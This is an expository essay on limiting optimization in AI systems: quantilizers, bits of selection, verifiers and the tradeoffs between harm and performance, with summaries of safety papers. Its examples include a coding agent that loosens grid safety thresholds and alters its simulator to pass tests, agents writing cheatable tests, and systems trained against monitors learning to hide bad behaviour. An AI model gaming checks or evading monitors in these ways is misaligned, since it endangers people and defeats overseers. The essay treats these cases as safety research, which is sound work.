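Li, Qian and Mou (2026), in *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, extend curves by fitting a bell curve to only the highest scores. Suppose the top tenth of a pool has an average score of 77.5 and a standard deviation of 4.1. In the top tenth of any bell curve, the standard deviation is 0.411σ and the average is 1.755σ above the centre, where σ is the standard deviation of the whole curve. The fitted curve therefore has a σ of 10.0 and a centre of 60, and the designer can calculate the average of any smaller fraction from these two values. Li and colleagues prove that, if the tail is bell-shaped, the error in the predicted best-of-n score shrinks roughly as √(log n/m), where m is the number of samples. They found such tails in two sets of 5,000 scores whose overall distributions were irregular.

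The two papers are compatible because Li and colleagues predict the score used to select outputs, while Gui and colleagues warn about the true measure. A designer can use the fitted tail when the score is the true measure. When the score is a proxy, the fit does not show whether performance on the true measure is still rising.

The pool only has to cover selection up to the permitted amount. If the curve has not reached the target by 6.64 bits, the task needs more selection than is permitted. The pool is more likely to be too small when the base distribution is very safe. With a harm rate of one in ten billion, the same tolerated rate permits 19.9 bits, and that much selection would leave only one output from a pool of a million samples. The designer can either collect more data or stop at the strongest selection that the pool can measure reliably.

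### Setting q from the reliability of the score

So far, the designer has set the limit by choosing what rate of harm to tolerate. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on the theory of agents that are part of the world they act in, raises the questions of where that rate should come from and how to estimate the expected error. It warns that increasing a quantilizer's strength seems to improve performance while the risk grows, until the quantilizer fails, possibly suddenly.

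An alternative is to set the amount of selection based on the accuracy of the score. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* gives an early version of this for rewards between 0 and 1, where at most a fraction ε of states display a false reward. An agent spends its time in states that display at least δ. Suppose these make up at least 1 − δ of all states. In the worst case, they include all the false states, each with a true reward of 0, so the average true reward is at least δ(1 − ε/(1 − δ)). This bound is highest when δ = 1 − √ε. If 1% of states are false, the agent should accept any state that displays 0.9 or more, which guarantees an average true reward of at least 0.81.

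The earlier guarantee for quantilizers, that true performance is at least the expected score minus k/q, also leads to a choice of q. Here k is the most by which the score overestimates the true measure on average under the base distribution. For a bell-shaped score, the guaranteed gain over the base distribution's average score is (σφ(z) − k)/q, where z is the cutoff and φ(z) the height of the bell curve there. This is highest when it equals σz, so the designer should lower q until the cutoff score equals the guaranteed average:

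| Average overestimate k | Bits of selection | Guaranteed gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4σ | 1.0 | 0 |
| 0.1σ | 2.45 | 0.90σ |
| 0.01σ | 5.25 | 1.94σ |
| 0.001σ | 8.25 | 2.72σ |

This rule permits much selection only when the score is very accurate. Carey adds in *When to use quantilization* that plain imitation gives the best guarantee unless some fairly common group of actions does substantially better than average.

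#### Gillen's rule

In *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* (Gillen, 2023), Jeremy Gillen objects to choosing q from a tolerated level of harm because we know neither the cost function nor how much cost is too much. Gillen replaces the single score with a probability density over each policy's possible true value, from 0 to 1. The loss for a policy is minus the logarithm of the density at its true value, so a confident mistake gives a large loss. The derivation is:

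1. Held-out examples, graded by people, give an upper limit B on the average loss under the base distribution.
2. A log loss can be negative, because a density can exceed 1. Adding C, the logarithm of the highest density, makes it non-negative. (The formula for C in the post has the wrong sign.)
3. Taylor's bound applies to any non-negative cost. After selection with a ratio cap of 1/q, the average loss plus C is therefore at most (B + C)/q.
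4. Many assignments of true values to policies satisfy this limit. For each possible selection, find the assignment with the lowest average true value, then choose the selection for which that lowest average is highest.

The last step determines the amount of selection, so a more reliable score automatically allows more of it. The result is often a quantilizer, but sometimes the rule also drops the highest-scoring policies because their estimates are too uncertain.

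The limit in step 3 weakens quickly. Suppose the density never exceeds 4, so that C is 1.39 nats, and B is −1 nat. A flat guess over the whole range has a loss of zero. Beyond 1.8 bits of selection, the limit on the average loss is above zero, so the bound no longer guarantees that the score predicts true values any better than that guess. Gillen acknowledges that the method will strongly limit capabilities until people have much better ways to teach a system what they value. The bound also provides little information about situations with zero probability in the training data.

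One reader objected that almost any method of restraining a system, including reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, is optimal for some worst-case problem, so the choice of method depends on which worst case designers care about. Gillen agreed but argued that this worst case uses a quantity people can measure. Another reader expected designers would always be tempted to allow slightly more selection. Gillen hoped that deriving q from theory would make them less tempted to adjust it. A third asked how the rule would handle plans made of individually ordinary actions, and Gillen had no proof that building a plan step by step would preserve q.

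Gillen's rule does not replace a limit on rare harm. True values lie between 0 and 1, so a one-in-ten-thousand chance of the worst possible outcome lowers the average by at most 0.0001. The rule would allow that risk in exchange for a small improvement elsewhere, unless the scale places ordinary results extremely close together. A designer can calculate both limits and use the stricter one.

### Catastrophe under strong selection

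In the energy-grid example from Marklund and colleagues, a highly capable coding agent maximizes a proxy that rewards it for avoiding outages and passing simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. These changes create a serious risk of a catastrophic blackout.

Their definition of catastrophe uses two baselines. The first is the best average result from a policy chosen with no information about the environment or the designer's wishes, such as a randomly initialized network. This policy achieves little but does little damage. The second is the result when a capable agent maximizes a meaningless objective. They expect this to be far worse, because the agent would rearrange the world to suit that objective. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a threshold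 v between the two baselines.

They prove that avoiding catastrophe requires a proxy with at least D/a bits of information about the true reward. Here a is the highest probability, averaged over possible environments, with which a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome. D is the KL divergence between two biased coins, one landing heads with probability v and the other with probability slightly above the average reward from the meaningless objective. Roughly, D reflects the information needed to identify one safe outcome, and 1/a the number of alternatives needed in case the first ones are unattainable. These bits measure information the designer supplies, so they are not comparable with bits of selection.

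If v is 0.5 and the second coin's probability is 0.001, D is about 4 bits. If a is one in a billion, the designer would have to supply 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte, which is feasible. Marklund and colleagues reach a prohibitive figure by supposing that specifying one safe outcome could take terabytes, since an outcome is the entire record of what the agent will observe.

The theorem also assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. In a second version, the agent generalizes perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, and a becomes the probability of reaching a group. Marklund and colleagues argue that this hardly helps, because outcomes in a group tend to be attainable or unattainable together. If instead a group had a billion outcomes, each attainable one time in a billion independently of the others, the agent could reach the group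 63% of the time, and 1/a would fall from a billion to 1.6. People's preferences do generalize, so the theorem is stronger evidence that catastrophe is possible than that it is nearly inevitable.

Their result on limited optimization starts with a random choice among the best uninformed policies and tilts that choice towards the proxy. However little information the designer can supply, some proxy and some strength of tilting do better than the random choice. The proof uses a proxy equal to the true reward times a small constant η, plus independent noise. At zero selection, the slope of the true performance curve is η times the average variance of true reward among the starting policies. This slope is positive whenever some of those policies are better than others.

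The two theorems support having a limit but do not determine its size. One concerns an agent that fully maximizes the proxy. The other applies to a proxy with convenient errors and guarantees only that some amount of selection helps. A designer still has to measure the harm rate and the true curve to find where to stop between these extremes.

The starting point also affects how much selection is safe. Marklund and colleagues start from policies that are harmless because they are incompetent, whereas a trained language model already has many of the skills needed to cause serious harm. Suppose a random policy causes a given harm with probability 2⁻⁴⁰ and a capable base model causes it with probability 2⁻¹⁵. If the designer tolerates a probability of one in ten thousand, the permitted selection is 26.7 bits from the random policy but only 1.7 bits from the capable model.

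## What designers can do when a task needs too much selection

In the running example, reaching an average mark of 95 takes 10.67 bits of quantile selection, but the designer may use only 6.64. To close this 4.03-bit gap, the designer can reduce the selection the task needs, make more selection safe, or give up part of the task. Some of these changes help against only certain harms.

### Improving the base distribution

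If a better model's answers average 70 instead of 60, the target of 95 is 2.5σ above the average, and quantile selection reaches it with 5.96 bits. Keeping the average at 60 but widening the spread from 10 points to 14 has the same effect, because the 35-point gap to the target is then 2.5σ. But if the new model does harm more often, the permitted amount of selection falls too.

| Change to the base distribution | Required bits | Permitted bits |
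|---|---|---|
| None | 10.67 | 6.64 |
| Average 10 points higher | 5.96 | 6.64 |
| Average 10 points higher, ten times the harm | 5.96 | 3.32 |
| Average 20 points higher, ten times the harm | 2.59 | 3.32 |

With the 10-point improvement, the plan fits only if the new model does harm at most 1.6 times as often as the old one.

A designer can also change the base distribution with a prompt. *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a post about building quantilizers from language models, suggests asking the model to write as a good person who wants to accomplish the task. Adding that the person is extremely capable should improve the results but make bad outcomes more likely. For example, the model might play a biologist whose valuable invention happens to make engineered pandemics easier.

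A prompt like this also applies selection. Suppose one in 32 of the people the model would otherwise imitate is that capable. Restricting the model to those people can make an output up to 32 times as likely, which is 5 bits of selection. The designer must add those bits to the total if the evidence about harm comes from the model without the prompt. The designer can instead measure the harm rate again with the prompt in place, but that takes another few million outputs when the rate is about one in a million.

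A commenter on the post suggested improving the base distribution gradually by feeding a model's outputs back into its training data to raise the quality of its typical work. If each round kept the better half and the model learned to reproduce it exactly, five rounds would amount to selecting the best 1/32 of the original distribution. The post's author replied that a continuous path might still lead from an average human to a dangerous model, but preferred the gradual approach to asking for superhuman work directly.

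### Improving the score

A more accurate score reduces the required selection and leaves the permitted amount unchanged. Take the easier target of 80, and suppose each reward model's score is the true measure plus a normal error of the same variance. Averaging several models reduces the error, but only the part they do not share:

| Reward models averaged | Bits if errors are independent | Bits if half the error variance is shared |
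|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.36 | 7.36 |
| 4 | 4.94 | 6.16 |
| 16 | 4.32 | 5.86 |
| No limit | 4.11 | 5.75 |

Four models bring the task within the limit of 6.64 bits in either case. Adding more models helps little once they share most of the remaining error. Collecting more comparisons can also help, but the achievable gain grows very slowly with the amount of data.

Better judges may improve a score more than additional data does. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's strategy for preventing severe harm from advanced AI. Its plan for misaligned systems starts with "amplified oversight", which uses AI to help people evaluate AI outputs. In one version, two AI systems debate in front of a judge, and each can argue that the other is lying by using tools that examine the other's internal workings.

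Improving the score cannot bring the target of 95 within the limit, because reaching that target takes 10.67 bits even when the score ranks outputs exactly as the graders would.

### Choosing a method with a lower ratio cap

In the running example, switching from best-of-n to quantile selection reduces the selection needed for each of the three targets by about 0.6 bits, which brings the target of 86 within the limit by 0.27 bits. A designer who already uses quantile selection can't reduce it further by changing methods, because no method reaches the same average score with a lower ratio cap.

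The designer estimates the cutoff score from a pool of outputs, then draws new outputs until one exceeds it. With a pool of 10,000, the best 1.2% is 120 outputs. Random variation in that count gives the amount of selection a standard error of about 0.13 bits, roughly half the 0.27-bit margin.

The method also takes a lot of compute. Selecting from the best fraction q takes 1/q draws on average, or 100 draws for 6.64 bits and 1,630 for 10.67 bits. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* concludes that quantilizing probably couldn't compete with training bigger models for longer.

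A reply to the post suggests training a second model on the selected outputs, so that later answers need only one draw. This takes less computation but loses the exact cap, because the second model only approximates the selected distribution. In a discussion on the newsletter of the research organisation Forethought, one participant called training a quantilizer an open problem.

### Splitting the task into checked steps

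Suppose a task has ten independent steps, and the base model gets each one right half the time. If a checker approves each step before the next begins, the system needs about 20 attempts at individual steps. If it can check only the finished work, it needs about 1,024 complete attempts, or 10,240 steps.

Both procedures use 10 bits of selection, so the task still needs more than the 6.64 bits permitted. In both cases, the result is a random draw from the sequences in which all ten steps are right. Each of those sequences becomes 1,024 times as likely, including any that combine correct steps in a harmful way.

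Separate checks give a better guarantee against harm within a single step. If a harmful trick in step seven lets the finished work pass a final test, selection could make that trick up to 1,024 times as likely. If step seven has its own check, which half of all attempts pass, selection can at most double the trick's likelihood. With a harm rate of one in a million per step, the expected number of harmful steps is then at most 20 per million tasks, compared with 10 for the base model. This assumes that the harm rate per step still holds after the earlier steps have passed their checks.

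Shah and colleagues describe myopic training, which makes harmful combinations of actions less likely. In ordinary training, a coding agent that writes both the tests and the program can earn a high reward by writing tests that are easy to cheat. Myopic training updates the agent on each step without using that step's later consequences, so the agent isn't rewarded for setting up an exploit in advance. Instead, an overseer rewards tests that look useful when they are written. Shah and colleagues report that Farquhar and colleagues used this method to avoid multi-step cheating in language-model agents, including in this example.

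This removes a reason for selection to favour the harmful combination but doesn't change the cap on it. Shah and colleagues note that a simple version may leave an agent unable to plan far ahead. They also find it hard to collect evidence of the benefit for a formal safety argument, because the method is most useful where overseers would not notice a problem.

### Filtering out harmful outputs

A verifier that rejects harmful outputs increases the permitted selection. If it misses a fraction m of them and wrongly rejects a fraction r of the harmless ones, the base rate of harm falls from h to about h·m/(1 − r). The permitted selection therefore rises by log2((1 − r)/m) bits. With no wrongful rejections, the running example becomes:

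| Miss rate | Permitted bits | Worst-case harm per million at 10.67 bits |
|---|---|---|
| No verifier | 6.64 | 1,630 |
| 10% | 9.97 | 163 |
| 6% | 10.70 | 98 |
| 1% | 13.29 | 16 |

The target of 95 is feasible if the verifier catches about 94% of harmful outputs. Wrongly rejecting 10% of harmless outputs would reduce the allowable selection by 0.15 bits. If the rejected outputs include many of the best ones, the task also needs more selection, so the designer has to measure the performance curve again after filtering.

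The bound holds whether filtering comes before or after selection. Harmful outputs that the verifier misses make up a fraction h·m of the base distribution, and selection can multiply that fraction by at most the ratio cap. But the miss rate among the selected outputs may be far higher than m, because selection can favour the harmful outputs that the verifier cannot recognize.

Measuring the miss rate takes many harmful examples. To be 95% confident that it is below 6%, the designer needs the verifier to catch 49 harmful outputs in a row. If one output in a million is harmful, finding 49 means checking about 49 million outputs with a more reliable test. A red team can produce examples faster, but these may differ from the harmful outputs that the base model produces by itself. For systems that may be misaligned, Shah and colleagues recommend a deliberately pessimistic version of red teaming,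 in which the red team controls the untrusted model and tries to get unsafe outputs past the safeguards.

Using the verifier's judgement as a training reward would make these calculations unreliable. Shah and colleagues warn that a system trained against a monitor may learn to hide bad behaviour instead of stopping it. A miss rate measured on the original model would then be out of date.

A verifier also lacks one advantage of Taylor's bound, which covers harms that nobody has listed. If 10% of harmful outputs are of a kind that the verifier was not built to detect, m is at least 10%, and the target of 95 still cannot be met. Adding a second verifier helps only if it detects what the first one misses.

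### Selecting only part of the action

Some harms occur in parts of an output that do not need selection. Suppose a system designs a bridge and writes an explanation for the client. A simulation can score the beam sizes without the explanation, so the system's designer can select among beam sizes and sample the explanation only once.

If the text does not depend on the beam sizes, misleading explanations are then no more common than in the base distribution, however hard the system selects. Suppose 5% of the base model's harm comes from the beam sizes and the rest from the text. At 10.67 bits, the worst case is 0.95 + 0.05 × 1,630, or about 82 harms per million, which is within the tolerated 100. The worst case exceeds the limit once the beam sizes account for more than about 6% of the base model's harm. If unusual beam sizes lead to unusual explanations, harm from the text may also increase,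 by up to a factor of 1,630.

Taylor proposed a form of this idea called targeted impact. According to MIRI, the designer requires the quantilizer to have low impact only within a specified, restricted domain. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* questions whether this avoids the trade-off between power and safety, because targeted impact seems to produce the same algorithm as ordinary quantilizing.

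In the bridge example, the algorithm is the same if the score ignores the text. Ordinary quantile selection of whole outputs then already leaves the text's distribution unchanged, and the designer gains only a better bound. The algorithm changes if the old score also covered the text. A grader who read both the design and the text might prefer designs with persuasive explanations, and selection would then make misleading explanations more common.

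Leaving out part of the output can greatly increase the selection needed. If beam sizes account for only half the variance in marks, the standard deviation due to beam sizes is 7.1 points, and a gain of 35 points takes almost 20 bits of selection instead of 10.67.

### Aiming for a set level of performance

A designer who needs an average mark of 80 doesn't need the highest possible mark. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) presents an algorithm for agents with goals of this kind. The designer specifies an acceptable range, called an aspiration, for one or more quantities. One of the paper's examples is to buy ten apples or oranges in total, for at most one euro each.

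With a single quantity, the algorithm works as follows:

1. For every state and action, calculate the lowest and highest expected totals that the agent could still achieve.
2. Choose a candidate action freely.
3. If that action would make the expected total too high or too low, mix in a second action that pulls it the other way. Give the freely chosen action as much probability as possible.
4. Carry out one of the two actions at random, set a matching aspiration for the next state and repeat.

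For example, if the candidate leads to an expected total of 12, the alternative leads to 4, and the aspiration is 10, the agent takes the candidate with 75% probability.

The designer can use the free choice in step 2 to add safety criteria. Dima and colleagues suggest preferring actions that resemble those of a trusted policy, or that avoid states from which the agent could make the world highly unpredictable. They advise against fully optimizing these criteria, and note that an action chosen at random from the adequate ones is unlikely to be unusual in a harmful way.

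Requiring a system to meet an aspiration on average does not limit how strongly it selects. A system could average 80 by giving an unselected answer half the time and an answer from a group averaging 100 the other half. Getting that group by quantile selection means keeping about the best 1 in 12,000 answers, so the system makes some answers almost 6,000 times as likely, which is 12.5 bits. Keeping the best 5.8% reaches the same average with 4.11 bits.

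A narrower target avoids the extremes but still uses more selection than necessary. Only 1.1% of the base model's answers have marks between 79 and 81, so choosing only from those answers takes 6.5 bits. This removes the harmful outputs if they all have extremely high marks, but makes them 92 times as likely if they all fall within the chosen band. Unlike a ratio cap, aiming for a set level therefore helps only if the designer has reason to expect harm at the extremes.

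The designer can also include harm in the aspiration, for example by requiring at least a 95% chance of success and at most a one-in-ten-thousand chance of an undesirable event. This limits harm directly, but only for events that the agent's model predicts correctly. Dima and colleagues assume a finite environment with known probabilities, in which the agent never returns to an earlier state. They report promising preliminary experiments with learning for the single-quantity case.

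One objection to satisficers, an older design that accepts any action above some threshold, is that they could reach the threshold by building a maximizer. MIRI argues that a quantilizer can avoid this if handing control to a maximizer is very unlikely under the base distribution. Taylor's bound then limits how often the quantilizer would hand over control.

### Lowering the target or declining the task

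The running example permits an average of up to 86.7, so the designer could accept that instead of 95.

If difficulty varies, the designer may only need to decline the hardest cases. In the earlier example of problems with pass rates of 50% and 0.1%, the designer can let the system handle the easy ones, stop after 100 draws on the hard ones and pass any that remain unsolved to a person. With a perfect checker, 100 draws would solve about 9.5% of the hard problems.

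The designer can also narrow what the system does. Shah and colleagues discuss limiting AI systems to well-defined tasks and resources, more like tools than independent agents. They argue that this loses relatively little, because work such as finding cures for diseases requires deep expertise but rarely full autonomy. The base distribution then contains fewer ways to do harm, which raises the permitted selection. However, the people who set the tasks and check the results have more work to do.

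### Does useful work fit within a safe limit?

#### Imitating people

Some alignment researchers argue that imitating people can supply only a few bits of optimization. They consider asking a language model to predict alignment research from 2050. An accurate model might predict that a misaligned AI will have taken over by then, and would then output what that AI would write.

Suppose the designer could restrict the prediction to futures in which humanity keeps control. If the model gives those futures a probability of 1 in 32, the restriction takes 5 bits of selection. If the probability is one in a million, it takes 20 bits, and most of the remaining futures may be ones in which an asteroid strike or a nuclear war stopped AI development, with few in which researchers finished their work.

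Taylor's bound gives the same result. A restriction of 5 bits makes any other event at most 32 times as likely, so a one-in-a-million disaster stays rare. After a restriction of 20 bits, the disaster could be almost certain.

Critics reply that the model could imitate a present-day researcher instead of predicting the distant future. The researcher would work for a short period, leave notes, and start again at the same date with the notes but no memory. A takeover during that short period would still be possible, but much less likely. Others suggest running thousands of imitations of current researchers in parallel, with people reviewing the most promising ideas.

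Another reply is that an unlikely condition doesn't always require much optimization. A particular sequence of ten rainy and sunny days may have about a one-in-a-thousand chance of occurring, yet a model can easily describe a world in which it happened. But when an unlikely pattern looks deliberate, the model may infer that someone caused it. For example, if ten coins in a row all show heads, it is more likely that someone arranged them than that they landed that way in ten fair tosses.

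The argument is strongest for tasks at which people would almost certainly fail. If a trusted model already does a task well once in 50 attempts, the task needs 5.64 bits of selection, and the argument gives little reason to doubt that selection can help.

#### The cost in performance

Shah and colleagues do not expect quantilizers to improve safety enough to justify the loss in performance. They think limiting optimization restricts all of an agent's planning and execution, so performance would suffer significantly. They do not measure this loss. They add that, apart from myopic training with approval, most designs of this kind had not been tested in the most advanced systems by 2025, and they call for experiments on the trade-off.

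Performance curves can provide that evidence for individual tasks. An overall judgement would require such curves for the tasks people want done, and the harm rates of the models involved.

*Quantilizers and Generative Models* also doubts that quantilizing is worthwhile, because any power it adds to the base model also makes it more dangerous. A commenter replied that quantilizers should be compared with systems that don't start from a trusted distribution. The commenter also expected the trade-off from filtering to matter less than the risk that the base distribution is itself unsafe. If so, designers would gain more from reducing the base rate of harm than from slightly improving the selection method.

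#### Quantilizers and short strategies

A more theoretical objection is that a quantilizer performs about as well as a maximizer restricted to strategies with short descriptions, and is therefore no safer. The argument has two halves:

1. Suppose the base distribution gives any strategy that can be described in n bits a probability of at least 2^−(n+c), for some constant c. A quantilizer that keeps the best 2^−(n+c) of the distribution then does at least as well as the best n-bit strategy.
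2. Now take a long pseudo-random list of strategies drawn from the base distribution. One of the first few times 2^n entries is almost certainly among the best 2^−n. Describing its position takes about n bits, so a maximizer limited to slightly more than n bits can choose it.

The two systems achieve similar scores but may differ in how much harm they do. If the best short strategy is harmful, the maximizer always adopts it, whereas a quantilizer makes it at most 1/q times as likely as it is under the base distribution.

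The first half of the objection also depends on the base distribution favouring short descriptions. A distribution of human behaviour may not favour them. For example, "build a machine that seizes every available resource" is a short description of something people almost never do. The objection is therefore strongest when the base distribution is a random computer program. It may also apply to an imitator that gives extra weight to simple strategies, like the idealized one Cohen and colleagues studied.

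#### Pressure to allow a little more

Even a good limit is useful only if designers keep to it. Starting from 6.64 bits, each extra half bit in the running example adds about 1 point to the average mark and raises the bound on harm by 41%. Eight of these increases bring the average to about 95 and multiply the bound by 16, though each may look reasonable on its own.

Success at one level of selection may be weak evidence of success at the next. *Embedded Agency* distinguishes four ways in which optimizing a proxy can fail, and argues that they tend to appear at successively higher levels of optimization. The first is ordinary statistical error, and the last is adversarial failure, in which an agent exploits the proxy for its own ends. If the system's own optimization produces that agent, tests at weaker settings cannot detect it, because it will not appear until the optimization is powerful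 enough.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues for a fixed limit for a similar reason: nobody can know in advance when optimizing a proxy will start to do damage, or at what level of capability people will lose control. It suggests stopping optimization early to leave a safety margin, or restricting the model's capacity so that it cannot optimize further. A capacity restriction would be harder to relax under pressure than a limit set in a settings file.

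The designer can use Taylor's bound to calculate a limit without finding either point. Choosing the tolerated rate of harm before plotting the performance curve makes it harder to adjust the limit to fit the target.
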